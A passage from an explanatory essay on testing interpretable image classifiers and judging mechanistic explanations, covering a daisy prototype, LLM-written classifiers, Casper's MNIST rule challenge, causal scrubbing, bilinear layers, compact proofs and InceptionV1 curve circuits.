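The ordinary network isn't much better by this standard. Either classifier could still serve as a filter, since even the prototype would let the botanist skip three quarters of the photographs and lose only a quarter of the daisies. But a target of 76%, or even 92%, is far below what she would need to rely on individual answers. ImageNet has the same difficulty, because each class makes up only 1 in 1,000 pictures in the validation set. With 1,000 detectors as accurate as the prototype, about 240 would wrongly answer "yes" to any given picture. The program could instead pick the detector with the highest score, but nobody can predict from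 the balanced score how well that would work.

The calculation assumes equal accuracy on both kinds of picture, which a balanced score of 76% doesn't guarantee. A classifier that recognises 60% of daisies and rejects 92% of other pictures also scores 76%, and in the botanist's collection 0.7% of its "daisy" answers would be right. If it recognised 92% of daisies and rejected 60% of other pictures, only 0.2% would be right. A tester should therefore report both rates. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) gives an example from credit data. A language model asked which borrowers were at risk of default was right 50.7% of the time. It correctly identified 80% to 84% of the borrowers at risk but only 14% to 26% of the others, because about four in five of its answers were "at risk". Butler and colleagues argue that overall accuracy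 hides such a bias. An accuracy of 50.7% is already worrying in a two-class test, but the separate rates are needed to show what went wrong.

Choosing the non-daisies at random would also make the test too easy. If five of ImageNet's other 999 classes showed flowers, four random samples of 50 non-daisies would together contain only about one flower picture on average. A program that recognises flowers in general would then score about as well as one that recognises daisies. At least some of the non-daisies should therefore be similar flowers.

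### Parts that learn the wrong task

While building the prototype, Segerie and Gédéon noticed that one of the small networks had learned the wrong task and that the layer combining the parts had adapted to it. They concluded in the Manifund application's discussion that overall performance can't show whether each part has learned its intended task.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the petal network gives a score *p* between 0 and 1, the disc network gives a score *d*, and the combining layer computes

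flower head = 2*p* + 3*d* − 4

Now suppose that training goes wrong and the petal network gives a high score to everything *except* petals, so its output is 1 − *p*. The combining layer can learn different weights:

flower head = −2(1 − *p*) + 3*d* − 2 = 2*p* + 3*d* − 4

The two classifiers give identical answers for every picture, so they are equally accurate, but the second one's "petal detector" detects the absence of petals. A reviewer could find this error from the negative weight. A "disc" network that responds to grass would be harder to notice. If most daisies in the training pictures grow on lawns, the layer will give that network a positive weight, and the classifier may score better than one with a mediocre detector that does respond to discs.

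Gédéon suggests that combining the parts with a rule in plain code, such as "a disc surrounded by many petals", might prevent this, because only parts that do their intended tasks would give good results. The rule would exclude the negative weight, but not necessarily other wrong cues. If the parts are trained together to maximise the final score, a "petal" network could respond to grass around a yellow disc and still satisfy the rule. Training each part separately and then freezing it seems safer, but the petal network would then have to be tested separately to show that it detects petals.

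Segerie and Gédéon ran one such test on the prototype. They replaced the petal network with another that they had trained from a different random start on slightly different data, and accuracy didn't drop noticeably. This is better evidence than the total score because the combining layer couldn't adapt to the new network. It shows that the two petal networks are interchangeable for this layer. However, both could have learned the same wrong cue from similar training pieces, such as any pale shape with a smooth outline. The result would also be the same if the combining layer hardly used the petal network at all. A simple control is to replace the petal network's output with its output for a different, randomly chosen picture. If accuracy barely changes, petals contribute little to the answer, regardless of what the feature graph shows.

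The black backgrounds are another reason to test the parts. The petal network's training images showed petals only as isolated pieces. Segerie and Gédéon report that *some* of the networks still recognise their features fairly well in whole photographs, so a score on isolated pieces doesn't show how a part behaves inside the classifier.

Finally, the prototype isn't yet fully understandable. A person could read all 960 of the leaf network's parameters and still not know how it recognises a leaf. Segerie and Gédéon found that ordinary pooling didn't produce features that combine well, so they used another small layer instead and wanted to investigate what it had learned. The builders mostly know how the task divides into parts. The parts are small networks that still need explaining, unless someone replaces them with code or sets their weights by hand, as researchers have done for curve detectors.

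### Classifiers that language models write

In more recent work, language models write the readable part of the classifier as well as the plan for it. *Evolving Interpretable Visual Classifiers with Large Language Models* (Chiquier, Mall and Vondrick, 2024) represents each class by a list of visual attributes in plain English. CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches a picture, scores the picture on every attribute, and the classifier picks the class with the highest average score.

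A program finds the attributes by starting with random lists of them and measuring how well each list separates the training pictures. It then gives several lists and their results to a language model, which proposes a new list. The program keeps the new list if it works better, and repeats the process. The program doesn't give the language model the names of the classes, so the model can't just reproduce textbook descriptions of them.

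Chiquier and colleagues tested this on five families of plants, animals and fungi, each with five or six similar species, and on two sets of invented objects.

| Pictures | Guessing | CLIP with class names | Evolved attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichens | 17% | 23% | 48% |
| Wrasses | 20% | 32% | 44% |
| Wild ryes | 20% | 32% | 58% |
| Manzanitas | 20% | 26% | 58% |
| Bulrushes | 20% | 26% | 42% |

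The evolved lists scored 79% and 59% on the invented objects, against 39% for CLIP with the made-up names. These are clear improvements for difficult species, but the scores for the species are all multiples of 1/50 or 1/60, which suggests only ten test pictures per species. The margin of error around 58% would then be about 14 points either way. The comparison also includes no ordinary network trained on the same pictures, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by using readable lists.

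The lists make some bad cues visible. Among the wild ryes, only the squirreltail commonly lives in dry habitats, and its evolved attributes were names of desert plants. Chiquier and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage, since an auditor can read the list and spot the bias. But the search selected those attributes because they improved the score, which shows why accuracy alone is a bad target.

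A person can read the attributes but cannot see how CLIP rates them. A high rating for "white petals" could depend on grass, and the list would not show this. Chiquier and colleagues also suspect that CLIP gives an object's name a high score when that name separates the classes. If the attributes for daisies included "daisy-like flower", CLIP would be doing the whole task, and the list would not explain how.

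The search treats each class separately. In *Self-Evolving Visual Concept Library using Vision-Language Critics*, Sehgal, Yuan and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical for more than 20 classes. Their program, ESCHER, finds pairs of classes that the classifier confuses and asks a language model for concepts that would tell them apart. On the 200 bird species of CUB, it raised the accuracy of an existing concept-based classifier from 63.3% to 83.2%. Asking for the same number of concepts without feedback about the confusions gave only 66.1%.

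The feedback may not have helped the language model find better concepts for CUB. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the confusion scores with random numbers and removed the record of earlier attempts, accuracy on CUB was still 82.4%, which kept 96% of the improvement. The random version kept only 18% of the improvement on a collection of car pictures, so the feedback did matter there. On CUB, the gain may come from comparing species in pairs or from the repeated rounds of training. (Concept lists made of random words raise a similar doubt about what such scores show.) Without trained weights, ESCHER's concepts scored 63.3% on CUB, slightly less than the 64.8% that CLIP gets from the species names alone.

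In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) avoid CLIP by having the language model write the measurements as code. Each measurement is a Python function that turns a picture into one number, and decision trees combine these numbers. One version of the method grows a tree step by step, finding the branch with the most errors and asking the language model for new functions that could separate the classes there. The finished classifier contains no neural network. Poesia and Sampaio report accuracy comparable to that of neural networks, but the only pictures they used were MNIST digits and the similarly small pictures of clothes in Fashion-MNIST.

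Their classifiers can be very long, and one of their chess models uses up to 50,000 lines of code. Lipton's point about long lists of rules applies here, since a person can read any one function but probably not all of them. Readable code can also hide what it does. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to put harmful behaviour into code that looks innocent.

Wang and Ye (2026), in *When LLMs Analyze Scars*, use much shorter code to distinguish keloids, scars that grow beyond the original wound, from hypertrophic scars, which stay within it. A language model writes code that measures colour, texture and shape, and a small classifier uses the results. Wang and Ye report that this beats deep networks when there are few training pictures. One measurement divides the scar's area by the area of the smallest convex shape around it, and they link this ratio to spread beyond the wound.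 But the ratio measures only how irregular the outline is, not where the wound was, so a keloid with a smooth outline could look confined to the wound. A surgeon helped design the instructions for the language model, but someone would still need to check such measurements against real scars. The code makes this gap easier to find than it would be in a deep network.

Some programs combine code with an opaque recognition model. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) searches for a short rule, built from functions that call a vision-language model, that separates positive from negative examples. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar model to write Python programs for visual puzzles and to repair those that fail on the training pictures. Both methods learn from few examples, so a perfect training score is weak evidence that a rule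 will work on new pictures. A rule that answers at random has a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting 12 pictures right, so a search through tens of thousands of unrelated rules would find several that fit by luck.

### What a better target would include

An accuracy target is still useful, because without one a builder could offer a classifier that is easy to understand but doesn't work. The target also needs conditions that prevent a builder from reaching it with misleading or opaque parts.

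The classes should be drawn at random after the builder has fixed the method. Daisies are a convenient choice because they have a few distinct parts, while 120 of ImageNet's classes are dog breeds, which mostly share the same parts. Five classes are a small sample, and a random draw of five has about a 53% chance of including no dog breeds. Even if the method succeeds on all five, we can only conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on no more than 45% of ImageNet's classes. Showing with the same confidence that it works for at least 90% of them would require 29 successes out of 29.

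Each part needs its own test on whole photographs, labeled by people who didn't train it. The petal detector's test photographs should include petals on gravel, white butterflies and lawns without flowers. Butler and colleagues point out that when a language model fills in the features, its mistakes enter the classifier's training data. Mistakes in CLIP's ratings and in hand-sorted petals do too.

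The tester should also interfere with the parts. The builder states in advance what should happen if, for example, the tester paints the disc green or replaces the petal network's output with its output for another picture. *DiSciPLE* (Mall, Phoo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this test on programs that estimate quantities such as population density from satellite pictures. It removes one operation at a time and measures how much worse the estimates become. It also deletes features whose weight is less than 5% of the largest weight, so that unused parts don't make the program look more informative than it is.

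Testing on pictures from new surroundings can reveal that a model relies on cues that help it mainly on a normal test. Mall and colleagues trained programs to estimate plant biomass in the north-eastern United States. At new locations in that region, a large neural network made smaller errors than their program (21.2 against 24.8). In Washington state, the network made larger errors than the program (35.4 against 31.1). A target that covered only the north-east would have favoured the network, even though it did worse in Washington.

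Finally, the target should limit the number of parameters in the classifier's opaque components. This measure is crude, but it distinguishes a 960-parameter leaf detector from CLIP, which has more than 100 million. The limit should apply to the whole classifier, because a builder could meet a per-component limit by using thousands of small networks. The target should also exclude any component that can recognise the class on its own.

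The table puts these conditions together. The pass marks are only examples, and a different use would need different ones.

| Condition | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Random classes | 29 ImageNet classes, with every result reported |
| Accuracy | At least 90% recovery on average and 75% for every class, with separate rates for members and non-members |
| Non-members | Half from the most similar classes |
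| Parts | Each at least 90% correct on a balanced set of whole photographs |
| Interventions | Lower end of the 95% interval above 80% correct predictions |
| New surroundings | No larger loss of accuracy than an ordinary network |
| Opaque components | At most 5,000 parameters in total, and no component that recognises the class alone |

If an ordinary network scores 92%, a recovery of 90% means an accuracy of 87.8%, almost 12 points more than the prototype achieved. The prototype would probably meet the size limit, but the classifiers that use CLIP would be more than 20,000 times too large. Poesia and Sampaio's programs contain no opaque components and are nearly as accurate as neural networks, but so far only on images of digits and clothes.

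## Recovering the whole rule of a small image classifier

Someone who builds a classifier from named parts knows the intended design, but when somebody else has trained the network, the design has to be worked out from the finished weights. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, who later helped to run the trojan competition, challenged people to do this. He made up a yes-or-no rule for MNIST digits, trained a small convolutional network on the resulting labels, and published the network without the rule. Entrants had to find the rule and show how the network carries it out. Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers in this field had often picked networks and tasks that suited their methods, so he wanted a task that they hadn't picked.

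Casper gave four hints: the labels are binary, the network gets 95.58% of the test pictures right, the rule fits into one sentence, and a certain picture of a handwritten "1" may help. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn started on the problem at a hackathon, and Casper confirmed their answer. Their solution is a good test case for claims of full understanding, because he knew the true rule and the network is small enough to examine unit by unit.

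### The rule

Casper numbered the classes 1 and 0. Here class 1 is "yes" and class 0 is "no", to avoid confusion with the digits. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn compute a similarity score *s* between a picture and the "1" from the hint, the clue:

*s* = sum over all pixels of (picture's brightness) × (clue's brightness − 0.5)

The label is "no" if *s* lies between −17,305 and −7,762, and "yes" otherwise. So a picture gets a "yes" if it clearly resembles either the clue or its inverse, a dark "1" on a bright background. (The summary of their write-up mistakenly gives class 0 for both outcomes. Pictures outside this range belong to class 1.) Of the 60,000 training pictures, the rule labels about 17,000 "yes" because they resemble the clue and 14,000 because they resemble the inverse. The other 29,000 are "no".

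A bright pixel adds half its value to the score where the clue is white and subtracts half where the clue is black. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 in the picture and the clue has no greys, the thresholds mean that the rule outputs "no" when the picture has between 61 and 136 more fully white pixels off the clue's stroke than on it. A thin "1" in the right place falls below that range, and a fat "0" can exceed it.

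Casper had written the rule differently. His version adds up the absolute differences in brightness between the picture and the clue, and says "yes" if this distance is small or large and "no" if it is medium. The two versions are almost the same. Put both pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the picture's pixel *x* and the clue's pixel *c*. If *c* is 0, the difference is *x*, and if *c* is 1, it is 1 − *x*. Both are equal to *c* − 2*x*(*c* − 0.5). Added up over all pixels, this gives

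distance = (total brightness of the clue) − 2*s*

The clue's brightness never changes, so a band of distances is also a band of scores. The same formula holds for a grey clue pixel if the matching pixel in the picture is pure black or white. The two versions can therefore differ only because of pixels that are grey in both the clue and the picture.

### From 200 units to two detectors

The task also required finding the mechanism, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn looked at a layer of 200 units just before the two outputs. They plotted each picture's activity in this layer along the two directions in which the activity varies most, which together cover about 90% of the variation. The pictures formed a V, with the "no" pictures at its corner and the "yes" pictures along its two arms.

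Feature visualisations suggested what the arms meant. Many units produced an image of a "1" and were active along one arm, while others produced its inverse and were active along the other. When the researchers added the clue to the plot, it lay further out on its arm than any other picture. The picture furthest out on the opposite arm was a "0", which didn't help, so they tried the inverted clue, and it matched that arm's direction.

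In this account, 48 of the 200 units detect the "1", 31 detect its inverse and 121 do nothing useful. Both kinds of detector push the network towards "yes", and it defaults to "no" when neither kind responds strongly.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tried switching off the detectors. Setting them to zero gave confusing results because the inverse detectors normally rest below zero, so a zero acted like a weak detection and turned almost every answer into "yes". Setting each unit to its lowest value in the data worked better. Switching off the inverse detectors this way reduced accuracy to about 50% on pictures that resembled the inverse, while switching off the "1" detectors hardly affected accuracy on those pictures. For pictures that resembled the "1", the effects were reversed, as the account predicts.

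### Causal scrubbing

The strictest test they ran was causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It turns an explanation into a list of changes that should make no difference to the network's answers. For example, if a unit encodes only whether a photograph contains a yellow disc, the tester should be able to replace its activity on one daisy photograph with its activity on any other photograph that has a yellow disc, without changing the network's answer. If the unit also encodes information about the lawn, some of these swaps will change the answer. If a unit is supposed to be irrelevant, its replacement activity can come from any picture. The tester makes all the permitted swaps at once, many times over, and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved.

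Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for using activity from real pictures instead of zeros, because zeros can push a network into states it never normally reaches. The failed test with the inverse detectors is a good example of this.

For Casper's network, the account permits these swaps:

- An idle unit can take its activity from any random picture.
- A "1" detector can take its activity from any other picture that shouldn't activate it, if the current picture shouldn't either.
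- If the current picture should activate the "1" detectors, the replacement must come from a picture with nearly the same similarity score.
- The inverse detectors follow the same rules, with their own part of the score range.

With all these swaps, the network kept 93% to 94% of its original labels. The share fell below 93% only when Heimersheim and Hobbhahn let the similarity scores differ by more than 1%. The network would have kept about half its labels if every unit had taken its activity from one random picture, so this is a strong result. It supports the claims that 121 units carry almost no information the network needs and that the other 79 matter mainly through the similarity score.

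Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis. The test checks only which pictures a part of the network treats as equivalent. The claim that the 48 units respond when a picture does *not* resemble a "1" would permit the same swaps and get the same score. A vague explanation can also pass easily. The claim that every unit matters and no two pictures are equivalent permits no swaps, so it preserves 100% of the labels. A scrubbing score is therefore informative only with a description of how much the tester was allowed to swap.

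### What "solved" leaves out

The recovered rule gives the same answer as the network on 96.2% of pictures. Always guessing "yes", the larger class, would match the network on about 52%, so agreement corrected for chance is (96.2 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 92%. Casper called the solution thorough and the result a clear win for mechanistic interpretability.

But the network mislabels 442 of the 10,000 test pictures (4.42%). Casper's own rule gives the correct label by definition, so it agrees with the network only on the other 95.58%. A rule that describes the intended task and none of the network's mistakes would therefore score almost as high as the recovered rule, although the two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the recovered rule's 96.2% probably refers to the training pictures. On a balanced set of the network's right and wrong answers, like the one in the daisy test, Casper's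 rule would do no better than guessing.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn think the remaining disagreements are plausibly due to the network's errors. This may well be right, but it doesn't explain why the network gets these particular pictures wrong. Their account suggests that if the network estimates similarity with a few dozen imperfect detectors, its errors should cluster near the two thresholds, where a small mistake in the score changes the label. A tester could check this by plotting the error rate against the score. If many errors turned up far from the thresholds, they would need another explanation.

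The account also doesn't explain how the convolutional layers before the 200 units compute the units' responses. It describes what the units respond to, and for the earlier layers it relies on feature visualisations and on how closely the score fits the units' activity.

The solvers also had a clue, which was the template in the rule. Casper regrets providing it because one person found the rule just by playing with the network, without studying any mechanism. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. The feature visualisations support him, since they showed a "1" and its inverse before the solvers put the clue on their plot, but it is less clear that the solvers could have recovered the exact template without the clue. As with the planted triggers, a natural flaw would come with no such hints.

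For his second challenge, Casper trained a small transformer to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes by a rule with several arbitrary pieces. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network works, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it because the network hadn't learned the rule. It seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs. Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" and concluded that researchers may be wrong to expect a neat program inside most networks. The digit classifier's rule could be recovered partly because that network had learned something close to it.

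### Reading the rule from the weights

A stricter standard would require the explanation to come from the weights, with no pictures involved. This is difficult in most networks because steps such as setting negative sums to zero make it hard to follow the weights through a layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid such steps. Their bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. Any output *u* of the layer can then be written exactly as

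*u* = λ₁(*v*₁ · *x*)² + λ₂(*v*₂ · *x*)² + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, each *v* is a pattern (an eigenvector), *v* · *x* measures how well the input matches the pattern, and λ is that pattern's weight (its eigenvalue). For an MNIST classifier, each pattern can be displayed as a picture.

Because the match is squared, one pattern can detect both an arrangement of bright and dark pixels and its inverse, as in Casper's rule. In a picture with only two pixels, for example, the output (*x*₁ − *x*₂)² is 1 if only the left or only the right pixel is bright, and 0 if both are bright or both are dark.

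Pearce and colleagues first trained networks to recognise ordinary digits. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The decomposition has 512 patterns in total, but keeping only a handful per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. The patterns also showed that networks trained without any safeguard against overfitting relied on odd pixels near the edge of the picture. Without running the network, the researchers used these pixels to construct masks that fool it.

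They then returned to Casper's task. One pattern had a large positive weight and was enough to do the task by itself. Two smaller ones seemed to reflect quirks of the training pictures and disappeared when the researchers regularised the network more strongly. The researchers didn't need a clue or the original pictures to extract these patterns.

This doesn't replace the earlier solution, because the method doesn't work on Casper's convolutional network. Pearce and colleagues trained a new bilinear network on the task, and its squared terms happen to suit a rule about a picture and its inverse. They also knew what to look for. Their result shows that a network designed for this kind of analysis can make such a rule easy to read, at least when it is shallow. In deeper networks, the outputs of a middle layer have no obvious meaning, so the researchers have to find meaningful directions with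 sparse autoencoders, which need data again. The decomposition is exact, but someone has to interpret the patterns, and the negative ones for the digit 5 were less intuitive than the positive ones.

### Proving a bound from the explanation

Another strict standard is that an explanation must be good enough to prove how accurate the network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to 151 small transformers. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so the researchers could also measure each network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.

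The explanation is that the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 makes it receive about 3.4 times as much attention. A proof can use this explanation to avoid checking most inputs, but it has to assume the worst possible values for everything the explanation leaves out. Causal scrubbing instead replaces the unexplained activity with ordinary activity from other inputs.

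| Kind of proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input, with no explanation | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Separate the network's three paths and check a subset of inputs | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The second proof's guarantee is less than 5 points lower, and the proof needs about four million times fewer operations. The third is shorter still, but its guarantee is much weaker because the explanation isn't exact enough to rule out that the networks are much less accurate than they really are. Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of similar length gave better guarantees for networks that the explanation described more faithfully.

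This makes a proof a demanding test, because a vague explanation gives either a long proof or a useless guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together. The main obstacle is noise. Each part of a network may deviate slightly from the explanation, but in practice these deviations mostly don't accumulate. Unless we can explain why, a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In one case, this assumption made the estimated error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was worthless. The problem would probably be worse in a network with many layers.

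Images are also harder to handle because no formula defines which grids of pixels show a daisy, whereas the largest of four numbers has an exact definition. One could prove a bound for a fixed set of test photographs, but running the network on them is easier. Casper's task is unusual because his formula gives the correct label for any picture. Even there, the theorem would have to specify which pictures count and how often each occurs. Random static would be easy to specify, but accuracy on static is weak evidence of accuracy on handwriting.

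### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation can pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. They tried to find out which method the network used, and where in the network it was carried out.

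The researchers searched in two directions. First they ran small parts of the network (circuits) in isolation and found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read every unit as a logical operation consistent with its activity, or 45,543 in total. Then they started from two candidate methods and searched for places in the network where each could be running. They tested each placement by swapping activity between inputs and checking whether the output changed as the method predicted, much as causal scrubbing does. Geiger (2025) describes causal scrubbing and related swapping techniques within a single theory, called causal abstraction. The researchers found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each method.

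When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations, presumably because this left less of the network unused. The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, of three units each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers.

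These counts need some caution because XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so many interpretations of a unit will fit by chance. A circuit that works in isolation is also like a sufficient set of pixels, in that it could produce the answer but may not be what produces it in the intact network. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that hardly matter.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this last possibility in language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using rarer or more common words as input. The circuits looked different, but parts found with one set of words also worked with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Counting circuits can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of mechanisms.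 This answers only part of the objection, because Méloux and colleagues also found different methods that fit the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against treating a single circuit as proof of a unique mechanism.

The problem may also depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of units are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. If this holds for image classifiers too, explanations would be least certain for borderline pictures, where errors are most likely.

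According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one to accept, because many incompatible circuits remain even after selecting for both faithfulness and minimal size. In one example, two minimal explanations are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises a different problem. Partial explanations are hard to compare under the strict form of causal abstraction, because an explanation either matches the network or doesn't. An account that preserves 94% of the labels fails by that standard.

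Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply seems good when the rival explanations agree. For example, Casper's distance and the solvers' similarity score give nearly the same label for every picture, so it matters little which one the network "really" uses.

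When rival descriptions of a network's rule disagree on some inputs, a tester can use those inputs to choose between them. For instance, Pearce and colleagues describe Casper's rule in terms of cosine similarity, which ignores a picture's overall brightness, but the solvers' score depends on brightness. Dimming a picture by 5% would raise a score from −8,000 to −7,600, which crosses the threshold and changes the label from "no" to "yes", whereas the cosine rule would give the same label. Running Casper's network on a few hundred slightly dimmed digits that score near the threshold would show which description fits it better.

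## How much of a large image network has been explained

Casper wrote the rule that his digit network was trained on, so he could tell the solvers whether they were right. Nobody can do this for a network trained on ImageNet, because nobody knows a rule that sorts photographs into its 1,000 classes. A team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah made the most thorough attempt to explain such a network. They chose InceptionV1, a convolutional network from Google that won the ImageNet competition in 2014, and set out to study its units, of which there are about 10,000, and the weights between them.

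Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, based this work on three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Networks are made of features, and people can work out what each one responds to. A feature is a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read from the weights what a circuit computes.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks.

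One of their examples is a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. One path responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. Each path inhibits the other, and units at the end of the circuit respond if either path is active. The team also deleted a unit for heads and necks facing right, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right.

Such examples show that *some* features and circuits are understandable. After thousands of hours of looking at units, Olah and colleagues believe that this is typical, but they also write that they have "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. They call their evidence for the third claim anecdotal. It consists mainly of curve detectors and a few other simple features found in several networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

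### How InceptionV1 detects curves

Most researchers accept that image networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that single units detect ears or faces. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose a feature in between, the curve. They studied ten units in mixed3b, a 480-unit layer that is one of the network's first five. Each responds to curves at a different orientation, largely regardless of brightness, texture and colour.

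The network builds these detectors in stages. Units in the first layer detect edges, and later layers combine the edges into lines and short curves, and then into longer curves. The weights from a short-curve unit to a curve unit form a 5 × 5 grid, with positive weights arranged along an arc. To simplify, suppose the arc crosses five positions, each with a weight of +1 for a short curve that bends the same way as the arc and −1 for one that bends the opposite way. A complete arc scores 5, and an opposite arc scores −5. A straight line that excites the matching short-curve units at 30% strength scores 1.5. If the curve unit has a threshold of 3, it responds to the complete arc but not to the other two.

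Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that the ten units detect curves. Feature visualisations of the units show curves, and so do the ImageNet pictures that activate them most. The units respond as expected to drawn curves, and rotating a picture makes one unit stop responding as the next starts. The weights leading into the units make sense as a way to detect curves, and later units use their output to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. A version of the units with weights set by hand behaves similarly.

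This is much more evidence than researchers usually give for a unit, but the results are less clear-cut than the list suggests. To test one of the ten units, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated pictures, without seeing how strongly the unit responded to each. The pictures that produced strong responses nearly always contained a curve. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly, so the researchers weighted each response by its strength. (If a unit responds 90 times at strength 1 and 10 times at strength 20, the ten strong responses make up 200 / 290 = 69% of the total.) By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity.

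Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy pictures. When they visualised what had activated the unit, they found faint curves in many pictures labelled "unrelated", and they suggest that the unit detects these better than people do. They may be right, but if every disagreement counts as the labeller's mistake, almost no result could show that the unit isn't a curve detector. A fairer test would have a second person mark faint curves in a new set of pictures, again without knowing the unit's responses.

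The description is also imprecise. Some drawn curves raise a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average, but barely visible changes to a drawing can shift the response by several standard deviations. Someone who knows only that the unit detects curves at a certain angle could not predict these shifts in response.

### The version with weights set by hand

If the researchers understand how the network detects curves, they should be able to build a curve detector without copying the network's weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a small Python program that does this, following the account above to set the weights for hundreds of units in five layers. The original circuit has around 50,000 parameters, under 1% of InceptionV1's roughly 7 million.

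The artificial units respond approximately like the originals to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, but they handle colours and textures less well. The similarity is strong evidence that the researchers understand the main idea of the circuit, because they could not have chosen tens of thousands of suitable weights by luck.

It is less clear how much of the network's performance the artificial units restore. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems, that inserting them would "(mostly) recover the original performance". He gives no percentage and lists how much can be recovered as an open question. There seems to be no published figure.

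A tester could measure this with a variant of chance-corrected recovery, by running InceptionV1 with its own curve units, with the artificial ones, and with the curve units held at their average activity:

restored share = (accuracy with artificial units − accuracy without curve units) / (original accuracy − accuracy without curve units)

Suppose these accuracies are 70.0% for the original, 69.8% with the artificial units and 69.0% without any working curve units. The artificial units then restore 0.8 of the 1.0 percentage points lost, or 80%, although the raw ratio of 69.8 to 70.0 is 99.7%. Differences this small are hard to measure even with ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, so the tester should compare the networks' predictions picture by picture.

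### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units have no single description and are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They don't think it detects something common to all three, because its feature visualisations show whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny bonnets. Polysemantic units make circuits hard to read because the weight between two connected units with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 connections.

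The network sometimes mixes features that it had already separated. In one layer, a unit detects cars from wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the information about cars across several units that mainly detect parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has units, as long as the features rarely occur together. If they are right, the network may be more likely to make mistakes on a photograph of a dog in a car.

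DeepMind (2018) tested how much individual units matter by deleting them from image classifiers and measuring the loss of accuracy. Units that responded clearly to one class, such as cats, were no more important than units with no obvious pattern. Researchers who describe only the units they can interpret may therefore leave out much of what produces the network's answers.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curve detectors

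The ten curve units were supposed to cover every orientation, but Cammarata and colleagues' plots show two large gaps and some smaller ones. They thought units that respond to curves in two different orientations helped fill the gaps. Superposition suggests a more general explanation, that the missing detectors are combinations of units.

Suppose one unit detects curves that open upwards and another detects curves that open to the right. A curve that opens diagonally excites both at a strength of 0.7. Neither unit is a diagonal detector, but the pattern (0.7, 0.7) is. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such patterns. It receives a layer's activity *x* and tries to rebuild it as

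*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

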